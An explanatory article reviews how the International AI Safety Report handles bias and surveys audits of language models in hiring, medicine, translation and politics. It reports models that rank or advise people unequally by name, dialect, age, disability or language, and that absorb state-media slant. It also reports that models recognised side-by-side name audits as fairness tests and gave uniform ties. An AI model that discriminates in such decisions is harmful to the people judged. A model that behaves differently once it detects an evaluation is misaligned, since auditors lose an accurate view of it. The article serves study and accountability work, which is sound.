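# Bias in general-purpose AI as assessed in the International AI Safety Report

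## What the report says about bias, and whether bias belongs in a safety report

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reviews the scientific evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, such as a chatbot or an image generator. The project began in November 2023, when the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the work. The 96 contributing experts included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations. The UK government gave operational support and agreed to give the scientists complete independence. An Interim Report came out in May 2024, the first full edition (the 2025 report) in January 2025, and a second edition (the 2026 report) in February 2026.

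The International AI Safety Report summarises research and recommends no specific policies. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and what techniques exist to reduce them. The 2025 report sorts the risks into three groups. Malicious use is the use of AI to do harm, such as through cyberattacks or fake content. Systemic risks are effects on society, such as job losses or the concentration of the market in a few firms. Malfunctions are failures of the systems themselves. The report treats bias as a fault in the product, so it lists bias under malfunctions, between unreliable output and loss of human control.

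The International AI Safety Report defines bias as "systematic errors in algorithmic systems that favour certain groups or worldviews", which often lead to unfair outcomes. Discrimination is the unfair treatment of people because of attributes such as race, gender, age or religion. The definition of bias combines error with unfairness, but a model that has accurately learned the facts of an unfair world can also produce unfair outcomes. US mortgage lending records, one of the report's examples, may be accurate and still carry past injustices against minority borrowers into a new system. The report acknowledges that there is no settled way to distinguish data that reflect a real difference between groups, such as how common a disease is, from data that perpetuate bias.

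Five key messages open the section on bias:

1. General-purpose AI can amplify social and political biases, "causing concrete harm", with respect to race, gender, culture, age, disability and political opinion, among other things.
2. The causes are many. Training data come disproportionately from English-speaking and Western cultures, and design choices such as content filters also play a part.
3. Technical remedies have brought substantial improvements but do not always work, partly because the line between a harmful stereotype and useful knowledge is hard to draw.
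4. Researchers have recently found subtler forms, such as answers that change with the user's dialect.
5. Policymakers have to trade fairness against accuracy and privacy.

The first message is the boldest, and it fits poorly with the end of the same section, where the International AI Safety Report warns that difficulties in "evidencing harm from discrimination" may make it hard for governments to intervene. Many of the report's best-known cases also come from narrow AI, which does one job: facial recognition, predictions of reoffending, and healthcare tools that underestimated the needs of patients from marginalised racial and ethnic groups.

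### How bias enters a system

A table in the 2025 report, condensed below, traces bias through the life of a system, from data collection to users' reactions.

| Stage | Source of bias | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Sampling | A news dataset draws mainly on sources of one ideology |
| Data collection | Selection | Language data leave out non-Western languages |
| Annotation | Labellers | Annotators mark the speech of poorer people as unprofessional |
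| Curation | History | Hiring records carry past preferences into the model |
| Pre-processing | Choice of features | A health model leaves out age or gender, and its predictions lose relevance |
| Training | Label imbalance | A classifier learns from images that are 80% male and does poorly on women |
| Deployment | Context | An English-only model serves people who speak other languages and misreads them |
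| Evaluation | Benchmarks | Developers test mainly on US-centric material, and the model fails elsewhere |
| User feedback | Feedback loops | A recommender promotes whatever already attracts engagement |

Only one of these examples concerns hiring, but the neighbouring rows also apply to it. Suppose a firm wants a model that ranks job applicants. At the annotation stage, it pays people to grade recorded interviews for professionalism, and the graders mark down working-class speech without noticing. At curation, it adds ten years of its own hiring decisions. These records accurately show whom the firm hired, but if its managers preferred men, the model learns that preference as if it reflected merit.

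The firm then deploys the model at a new office abroad, where careers and qualifications look different, and the model gives applicants with unfamiliar backgrounds low rankings. In the last step, feedback, recruiters interview and hire from the top of the list, and those hires are used in the next round of training as evidence that the rankings were right. Applicants whom the model wrongly rejected never get the chance to do the job well, so the firm has no record of their performance with which to correct the model.

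This case shows why one fix is seldom enough. Correcting a firm's old hiring records does nothing about the foreign office or the feedback loop. The table's row on the choice of features also lists leaving gender or age out of the data, a natural first remedy, as a possible cause of bias.

The table does not show how much each source contributes to bias, so a reader cannot tell whether annotators matter more than benchmarks. It also covers the production of data more closely than the decisions of companies. The report's key messages list content filters as a cause of biased output, and its text adds reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Neither has its own row in the table. These stages may matter most for political slant, a systematic lean towards one side of contested questions.

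### Three editions

The project covered bias from the start. The Interim Report, formally titled Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), gave about two pages to "bias and underrepresentation". Underrepresentation means that a group, language or culture has less than its due share of the training data. The report predicted that the problem would "likely be a major challenge" for the foreseeable future. A separate chapter of about three pages covered debiasing (changing data, training or outputs to reduce bias) and the trade-offs between fairness and other goals.

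The 2025 report combined the two discussions in one eight-page section and added the lifecycle table. Its largest substantive change was to its coverage of political bias. The Interim Report had only one sentence on the subject, which cited evidence that RLHF can make models more politically biased and more likely to repeat a user's beliefs. The 2025 report has a full paragraph on it and includes "worldviews" in the definition of bias, so a slanted answer about taxation counts as the same kind of fault as a slanted ranking of job applicants.

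The report's wording also became more cautious in places. The 2024 text states that AI systems "exhibit a tendency towards intersectional biases", in which people with several disadvantaged identities fare differently from what each identity alone would predict. The 2025 text says that systems "may" show such biases and calls the evidence "nascent and inconclusive".

A dissent from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative on the advisory panel, appears at the back of the Interim Report, the first edition. Seoighe asked for future editions to cover human rights assessments done before AI systems go into use, and called their absence a significant omission.

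By contrast, the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its opening pages account for bias in a footnote: the 2025 edition "also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The table of contents went from thirteen risks in 2025 to eight, with only reliability and loss of control remaining under malfunctions.

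### The dispute over scope

People who think a report on AI safety should cover bias usually start by arguing that bias already exists and researchers have documented it, while loss of control is still largely a forecast. They can also cite precedent. Wang (2024) recounts in *Contesting AI Safety* that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as part of making systems safe. During the Bletchley summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. But some people who worry about bias don't want it treated as a safety issue. Chen (2023) quotes Harris's speech with some unease in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, because it tied policy to the idea of "safe AI" even while widening that idea.

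In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an article in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda for safety was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical approach" could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Lazar's research group, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, described this approach as placing the risks of a technical system within the wider social systems it belongs to. On that view, the safety of a hiring model depends largely on who uses it, on whom, and with what right of appeal. Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, served as a senior adviser to all three editions of the report, including the one that dropped bias.

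*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) makes a philosophical version of the argument. If safety work means preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, then every such effort should be judged on its merits, and it is arbitrary to treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. Anyone who leaves bias out therefore needs a reason based on the harm itself, such as its size or how much people can still do about it, though the argument does not show that bias deserves as many pages as biological weapons.

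Supporters of a narrow definition of AI safety think the wide one lumps together problems of very different importance. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Semafor in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that there is "obviously" a difference between existential risk and whether an image generator draws enough women in headscarves. He called the confusion purposeful and thought it served people with a diversity agenda. The image generator example is easy to mock, and a rejected job application or a missed diagnosis would have been a harder test of his argument. Still, the underlying worry is fair, because a term that covers every harm gives a government little help in deciding where to put its effort.

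Bengio and colleagues argue more calmly for narrowing the report's scope. They say that careful analysis of frontier risks is worth more because those risks are highly uncertain, and that other bodies assess the broader concerns. They do not claim that bias is trivial or solved. They cite the Bletchley Declaration, the statement that followed the 2023 summit, which emphasised "particular safety risks" at the frontier. The Declaration also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so both sides can cite it.

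The argument from uncertainty for leaving bias out is weaker than it looks. According to the International AI Safety Report 2025, nobody knows how to measure bias in general, what an acceptable end state would be, or how far politically slanted models change people's political views. With these questions open, the subject still needs synthesis. The argument from division of labour is stronger, because a report that covers eight risks can go deeper than one that covers thirteen, but it holds only if someone else actually covers bias.

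### Britain drops bias from its institute's remit

Between the two full editions, the UK government made a similar but blunter choice. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government (2025) called the change a "reset". According to the wording reproduced by the trade body ADS Group in *UK AI Security Institute established*, the government announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would work on the most serious risks. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among these risks.

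Officials presented this as continuity. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told reporters that its focus "from the start has been on security", according to Fortune (2025). The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* described the institute as no longer focusing on bias, which implies that it once did. The article quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, as one of the concerned experts.

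Only weeks earlier, Kyle had signed a foreword to the 2025 report, which has eight pages on bias. In a written statement of 24 February (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the minister cited the report again, this time for its warning that risks may come "from the models themselves". Bias is such a risk under the report's own classification. There is no evidence that the government influenced the narrower scope of the 2026 report, although the institute supplied part of the secretariat for both editions. The writers had full discretion over the content, and Bengio attributes the change to extensive consultation.

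### Whether the United Nations panel fills the gap

Bengio and colleagues name the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, as the body that covers the broader concerns. It has 40 members, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its mandate is to document scientific evidence and disagreement about non-military AI in a way that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The panel had not published an assessment when the 2026 report left bias out. Its first, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), was released on 1 July.

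Discrimination appears there several times, but briefly. One sentence in a passage on inequality says that poorly designed or tested systems can contribute to discriminatory outcomes, citing one paper about algorithmic hiring and two about ways of detecting or testing for discrimination. The part on human rights has two sentences on the right to non-discrimination. They say that biased AI can lead to discrimination, which is illegal in most jurisdictions, and that the harm often falls on groups such as women, children and racial minorities. A later heading says that harms fall disproportionately on marginalised people, but the evidence under it concerns deepfakes, online misogyny and the share of leading AI researchers who are men, not unequal decisions by a model. The panel says more about languages and about how states and developers influence model outputs.

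The United Nations panel's report fills only part of this gap. It has nothing comparable to the 2025 table on how bias enters a system, and it doesn't assess debiasing. But its classification of bias weakens the case for leaving bias out of safety. Its chapter on security lists bias among the prominent "alignment risks", meaning cases where a system's behaviour diverges from human goals and values, alongside frontier risks such as deception, sycophancy and loss of control. Five months earlier, another report chaired by Bengio had set bias aside as a broader concern.

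The panel may say more about discrimination later. It does not list discrimination among its evidence gaps or the subjects of its coming briefs, but briefs on courts and financial markets would be hard to write without discussing it. The next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

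## Whether models treat people unequally, and whom it harms

The best-known evidence for the 2025 report's claim that bias is "causing concrete harm" comes from narrow AI, such as facial recognition, reoffending scores and a health algorithm. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that the health algorithm underrated how ill Black patients were because it used past spending to measure need. General-purpose models have to be studied separately. Their developers rarely know who will use them to judge whom, so researchers have mostly had to test them on invented decisions.

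### How a matched-profile test works

Most of this evidence comes from matched-profile tests, which change only a name or another sign of group membership and compare the decisions. Economists used them on human employers first. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and the White-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than the Black-sounding ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to language models:

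1. They collected 6,007 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented candidates for each, with a school, a degree, grades and a work history.
2. They made two copies of each profile, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.
3. They showed the model one profile at a time, told it to act as a hiring manager, and asked for a yes or no to a phone interview.
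4. They counted the pairs in which the two copies got different answers.

With GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, the White-named copy alone got a yes in 953 of 24,024 pairs, and the Black-named copy alone got one in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The two copies are otherwise the same, so the name must have caused the gap.

The method can miss some bias. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, gives the example of a model that deletes names and pronouns before judging anyone. Such a model would pass every test of this kind, but it could still mark down schools, neighbourhoods or turns of phrase that are more common in one group. Names are also an imperfect signal of race, because they suggest social class too.

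### What the earlier studies found

The studies available for the 2025 report tested models that developers have long since replaced, so their results describe older systems. One of the most striking, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), tested three embedding models rather than chatbots. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, so it can rank documents by how closely they match a query. Wilson and Caliskan put names at the top of 554 résumés, used the models to rank them against 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and took the closest 10% for each job. White names were significantly overrepresented in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names were favored in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%.

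The 85.1% figure depends on which names Wilson and Caliskan used. The White names in the main test were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black ones, roughly in line with the US population. When they switched to equally common names, the result reversed, with the models favoring Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may have been favoring common names as much as White ones. That would still disadvantage applicants with rare names, but it would need a different fix.

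An earlier test of a chatbot had found the opposite. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no decisions about such matters as loans, visas, parole and job offers, then filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 questions. Compared with a 60-year-old White man, Claude 2.0 was more likely to favour women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and less likely to favour people over 60. When only a name hinted at race and gender, the advantages shrank sharply, and the advantage for Black people was no longer statistically significant. The 2025 report cites this study for the age result. The study's findings on race and gender are evidence against the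 view that models simply copy old prejudices.

Some of the early evidence in medicine concerned false beliefs about race. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested whether four chatbots would repeat discredited racial claims, asking each chatbot nine questions five times. All four gave wrong information about racial differences in skin thickness. In one answer, GPT-4 put normal lung function 10–15% lower for Black people than for White people of the same age and size. All four correctly rejected the claim that White people have larger brains. With 45 answers per model, the study could show that such errors happened but not how often doctors would encounter them.

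Tests of medical decisions gave mixed results. According to the systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups. But the review also lists studies that found little or no racial bias, including one in which GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. On gender, *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* found that 90% of the 1,000 heart failure patients GPT-4 invented were men, compared with about half of real patients. Its successor, GPT-4o, overrepresented men in 73% of the heart conditions tested, down from 93% for GPT-4.

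The most troubling of the older findings concerns dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave twelve models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. In part of the experiment, the texts in the two dialects had the same meaning. The researchers then asked the models directly about African Americans and compared the answers.

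When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 linked them most strongly with words such as "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". For the unnamed writers of African American English, its top words included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". Across the models, these hidden associations were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded from Americans since 1933. In hypothetical cases, the models also matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty for them more often. Training on human feedback widened the gap between open and hidden associations, apparently because it improved the models' answers about race without changing the associations they made with dialect. If so, a model that does well on a test using names can still do badly on one using dialect, and most of the later audits use names.

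### Which way the bias runs

Gaebler and colleagues provide some of the most realistic evidence that models favour women and minorities. They obtained 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including résumés and transcripts of recorded interviews, and made eight versions of each to cover four racial groups and two genders. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated the candidates. Women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally scored higher than White ones. On GPT-3.5, the pattern held when they changed the instructions, removed the interviews, or replaced the district's name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia.

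Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. When choosing who should get a benefit, such as a promotion or a mortgage, the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time. This fell to 54.1% when Rozado removed the gender field but kept the names. When choosing who should get a penalty, such as a layoff or an eviction, they picked the man 51.3% of the time. A general preference for women should have made them pick the man for penalties much more often, so "pro-female bias" is too simple a label. The effect of ethnicity was tiny, and it disappeared when Rozado removed the explicit ethnicity field.

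One explanation for the conflict is that the models changed. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models, and only GPT-3.5-turbo, the sole model from 2023, significantly favoured White or male candidates. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Ten of the twelve later models with results on gender favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no gap on race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias in the raw data and then improved.

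The age of the model can't be the whole explanation, because the evidence at the early end comes from a single model. Gaebler and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and found that it favoured women and minorities, as did Claude 2.0, from the same year. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but they also set different tasks. Gao and colleagues wanted one word about a bare profile, while Gaebler and colleagues had the model summarise a full application before scoring it. Realism can't be the whole explanation either, since one study used real adverts and the other real applications. The direction of the bias probably depends on the combination of model and task. If so, no single audit can establish whether a model is biased in every use.

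In a 2026 experiment on charitable aid, Lukk found that the format of the question changed how models treated minority applicants. The same models favoured these applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and changed only the applicants' names. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black candidates scored 0.047 points higher than White candidates on a five-point scale, a difference too small to count as a finding. Extra data ruled out all but a very small penalty for Black candidates when models ranked job applicants.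 The lending and triage tests were less sensitive and could have missed a penalty as large as the biggest in Lukk's experiment.

The order in which candidates were listed mattered at least as much as their race. Those listed first gained about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four, and most of the models Rozado tested also favoured the first name when being chosen was a benefit. An employer can fix this by shuffling the list.

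Vohra and Ravikiran also found a problem with the tests. When they showed a model four identical applications under different names, it declared a tie every time. When asked an open question about the purpose of such requests, the models called them fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. The models declared ties just as reliably when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference. But an employer can learn almost nothing from such an obvious side-by-side test. The test used by Gao and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem because the model sees only one profile at a time.

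Averages can also hide unequal treatment. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. Changing the applicant's name left the facts in the summaries largely stable but shifted the praise and criticism, mostly in extreme cases. When another model made hiring decisions from these summaries, its decisions were unstable in both directions rather than consistently worse for one group. An audit that measures only the average gap could miss this instability, even though an applicant can lose a job because of it.

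The evidence from name tests suggests that recent models show little or no gap between groups, and where one remains, it more often favours women and Black candidates. The preference for White names that Wilson and Caliskan reported is a poor guide to these models. The newer name tests do not overturn what Hofmann and colleagues found about dialect.

### Age, disability and compounding bias

The 2025 report called age and disability understudied, and they still are. At a leading conference on algorithmic fairness in 2023, papers were twice as likely to address race and gender as age. The large audits of 2026 have not closed the gap. Gao and colleagues gave both candidates in each pair the same age, and the audits by Rozado and by Vohra and Ravikiran varied only gender and race or ethnicity. Part of the reason may be that age is hard to vary on its own. A researcher can swap a name without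 changing anything else, but a 60-year-old with the work history of a 30-year-old would have an unexplained gap of three decades. Tamkin and colleagues avoided the problem by stating an age in each question. They found that older people did worse than younger ones, or no better, in almost every kind of decision.

Wilson and Caliskan describe an experiment by Glazko and colleagues (2024) in which ChatGPT ranked résumés. A résumé that mentioned disability in connection with an award came first in only 25% of cases. An award should help a candidate, so the result suggests that the word "disability" hurt the résumé's ranking more than the award helped it. The experiment tested one chatbot, which is now several generations old.

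Wilson and Caliskan found compounding bias, which the Interim Report called intersectional bias, because the gap between men and women depended on the candidates' race. White men and White women did about equally well, while Black women beat Black men in 66.7% of tests and lost in 14.8%. White men beat Black men in every test. The group that fares worst varies between studies. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit in which Black women received the least advantageous advice across 42 prompt templates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job-seekers reading adverts, some with subtly exclusionary wording. Black personas of both sexes reported the least interest in the exclusionary adverts, and there was no sign that gender changed the effect of race.

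The 2025 report's caution about compounding bias therefore still seems right. The report also named caste and tribe as neglected categories. These hiring audits all use American racial groups, so they give employers in India or Kenya almost no guidance.

### From a skewed score to a harmed person

A gap found in a test harms someone only if an employer uses the model on real applicants, gives it the signal that skews its output, and follows its advice. The employer's settings can matter as much as the model, since the choice of pass mark can decide which group benefits. In Gaebler and colleagues' analysis of GPT-3.5's scores for unaltered applications, women and Black and Hispanic candidates were more likely to get the top score of 5. With a pass mark of 4, White candidates passed more often, and with a pass mark of 3, the groups were about level. These estimates are imprecise.

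Small gaps can do serious harm at scale. A gap of 2.12 percentage points means about 212 fewer callbacks for every 10,000 Black applicants, and if many employers buy the same screening tool, the same people may lose out repeatedly. A human recruiter's prejudice affects only one firm's applicants. The later results of Gao and colleagues imply that the harm can also fall on White or male applicants, whom US law also protects.

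Evidence from systems in actual use is limited. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish independent audits of selection rates by race and gender. Gaebler and colleagues report that only nineteen audits appeared in the first six months. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and the law does not require those that find a disparity to do anything further.

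The leading court case is Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The claims include disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*, 2026). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, a position the judge called "odd" (Law360, *Workday Position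 In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

The ruling lets the claims go forward but does not find that the software discriminated against anyone. The case is weak evidence about general-purpose AI, because the rejections behind the original complaint date from 2023 or earlier, when few employers could have been screening applicants with chatbots. The phrase "concrete harm" therefore fits narrow AI well, but harm from general-purpose AI in hiring is still a reasonable fear, backed by experiments that disagree about who would be harmed. In medicine the errors are better documented, but Omiye and colleagues tested the models' answers and did not measure what happened to patients.

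Better evidence would have to come from inside the organisations that use these systems. An employer could keep the model's scores, the recruiters' final decisions and the race, age and disability that applicants report, and let outside researchers compare them. It could also hide names from the model for a random half of applications. Comparing the callback gap between groups in the two halves would measure how showing names to the model affects real applicants, after recruiters have overruled any of its decisions. Dialect is harder to hide, but a firm could randomly give the model either an applicant's own words or a version in standard English.

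None of this would show whether the model's rankings were right. To find out, an employer would have to hire some low-ranked applicants at random and see how well they do the job. Few employers will volunteer, since they would be paying people whom their software had ranked low.

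## Which languages, cultures and political views models favour

In a matched-profile test, fairness means that two applicants who differ only in name get the same answer. Language, culture and politics have no such obvious standard. A model will work better in some languages than others, and it has to respond in some way when a user asks about abortion. People disagree about whether a model can have a neutral default, meaning a way of answering that favours no group when the user hasn't asked for a particular viewpoint. A neutral default is fairly easy to define for medical facts, because a correct instruction is correct in every language. It is harder to define for culture and hardest for politics.

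### How scarce text leads to wrong answers

The 2025 report describes training datasets as "overwhelmingly likely to be in English and represent Western cultures". English is less dominant in raw web data. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of the web supply much of the text for training, identified a little over 40% of the pages it gathered in 2025 as English. That is still more than double the share of people who speak English, which is under 20%, and developers' choices can raise the proportion of English further. Meta reported that about 90% of the training text for Llama 2, its 2023 model, was English. The developers of today's leading models generally don't publish such figures.

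A model trained on little text in a language has few examples of how people use each word. Some 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya, but most studies of Tigrinya translation have used fewer than 20,000 pairs of sentences, according to *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025). In a collection that small, a word may appear in only one of its senses, and its medical sense is often missing.

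The model also processes such languages less efficiently. It takes in text as tokens, which are chunks of characters, and strings common in the training data get their own token. A common English word is usually one token, while a word in a rarer script can break into many. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, and a model can handle only a limited number at once. If a language needs five times as many tokens as English, its speakers pay five times as much to process the same document. A model that can fit a 500-page report in English could fit only 100 pages of the same report in their language.

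Developers can reduce the number of tokens a language needs by changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. When OpenAI did this for GPT-4o in 2024, a sample sentence in Gujarati went from 145 tokens to 33, compared with 24 in English. *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025) reports better translations with a tokenizer built for Tigrinya's script and word structure. The translation model was also trained further, so the tokenizer may account for only part of the improvement.

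Developers may not notice these failures if their tests miss them. The 2025 report calls MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, "US-centric". The paper it cites, *Are We Done with MMLU?* by Aryo Gema and colleagues, mainly counts mistakes. It estimates that 6.49% of the questions contain an error, which is little evidence of cultural bias.

*Global MMLU*, by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, provides much better support. Their annotators found that 28% of the questions they sampled required culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. "Western-centric" would therefore be more accurate, but it applies to only part of the test, since much of the rest covers subjects like mathematics. Translating MMLU doesn't remove this problem, because a Hausa version, for example, still tests whether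 a model can answer questions about American law.

### When antibiotics become insecticide

The United Nations panel gives examples of errors in Tigrinya, where machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. The examples come from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* by Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025). They ran 500 English sentences through Google Translate for each language, Tigrinya and Amharic. Half were public health information and half came from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries. Native speakers judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how dangerous any error was, and a physician who speaks both languages checked their judgements.

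Across the two languages, 46.6% of the translations from discharge summaries failed to keep the meaning, compared with 38.5% for public health information. In Amharic, a plan to "wean down" a medicine became a plan to cut off breasts. An instruction to take amoxicillin twice a day lost the name of the drug. These rates probably overstate how often an ordinary sentence goes wrong, because Nigatu and colleagues deliberately included sentences that changed a lot when translated back into English and also selected for medical terms.

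They then tried two fixes that didn't change the translation system. In one, a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, reworded the English first. This cleared up some ambiguities and converted pounds to kilograms correctly, but it also invented details, such as turning a "stump" into the remaining part of a hand. In the other, they translated through Arabic, a related language that Google Translate handles well. Both fixes reduced the number of life-threatening errors, but "antibiotics" still became "insecticide" in Tigrinya because the system lacked the right word.

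This case involves Google Translate, a translation service, though the UN panel presents it as evidence about generative AI. A chatbot might do better or worse. Models from chatbot developers make similar mistakes. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), Google's Gemini translated a Nigerian Fulfulde sentence about common ways to measure mortality as "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll." The evaluators still found Gemini's translations much better than those of the weakest systems, especially for medical conversations.

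### Whether more data would close the gap

The size of the gap between languages depends heavily on the model. In 2025 Weihao Xuan and colleagues put the same questions to 36 models in 29 languages for the MMLU-ProX test, and found gaps of up to 24.3% between languages with plenty of training text and those with little. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), evaluators judged medical answers in English and in Hausa, a major West African language. Models that a clinic could run on its own equipment gave harmful answers in 5% of English cases and 38% of Hausa cases. The one frontier model in the study gave no harmful answers in either language, and its average correctness score fell only from 2.00 in English to 1.75 in Hausa.

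This result suggests that the United Nations panel's statement that gaps "are not narrowing" is too general. Two of the three works the panel cites for it are surveys of social or gender bias, which are poor evidence of how performance has changed over time. But a result from one frontier model in one language doesn't show that the problem is over, and a clinic with a weak internet connection may have to use the kind of model that failed.

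More data would help, above all with missing medical terms. Nigatu and colleagues suggest collecting translations of those terms in a dictionary for training, which would be far cheaper than translating millions of sentences. But in *Evaluating Machine Translation Datasets for Low-Web Data Languages*, a study of datasets for Afan Oromo, Amharic and Tigrinya, Nigatu, Mamo and colleagues warn that putting quantity before quality when collecting data can produce tools that work badly and repeat social biases.

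Gaps in cultural knowledge are harder to fix with data, because much of culture was never written down. Digitised books and websites leave out oral traditions, as the 2025 report notes. A model can also be fluent in a language without knowing how its speakers live. The United Nations panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. Safeguards designed for other countries might miss it, and only people who know the setting are likely to think of testing for it. The panel also describes a health assistant in a national app that was 93% accurate at first-line triage, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. English scores alone would not have revealed this difference, though one comparison can't show whether local data, local testing or something else caused it.

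### Where political slant comes from

When a language has little text online, a government can supply a large part of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur, the highest share among the languages it covers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough evidence that such material changes models' answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, they traced Chinese state media from training data to chatbots' responses.

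Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for text that overlapped heavily with articles that the state had scripted or curated. They found such text in 1.64% of all documents and in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove the material just by blocking those sites.

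Researchers trained Llama 2 further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects had a weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

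Finally, they asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer was which, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government than its English one 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. The effect was stronger in larger models. In a version of the test judged by another model, the rate was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o.

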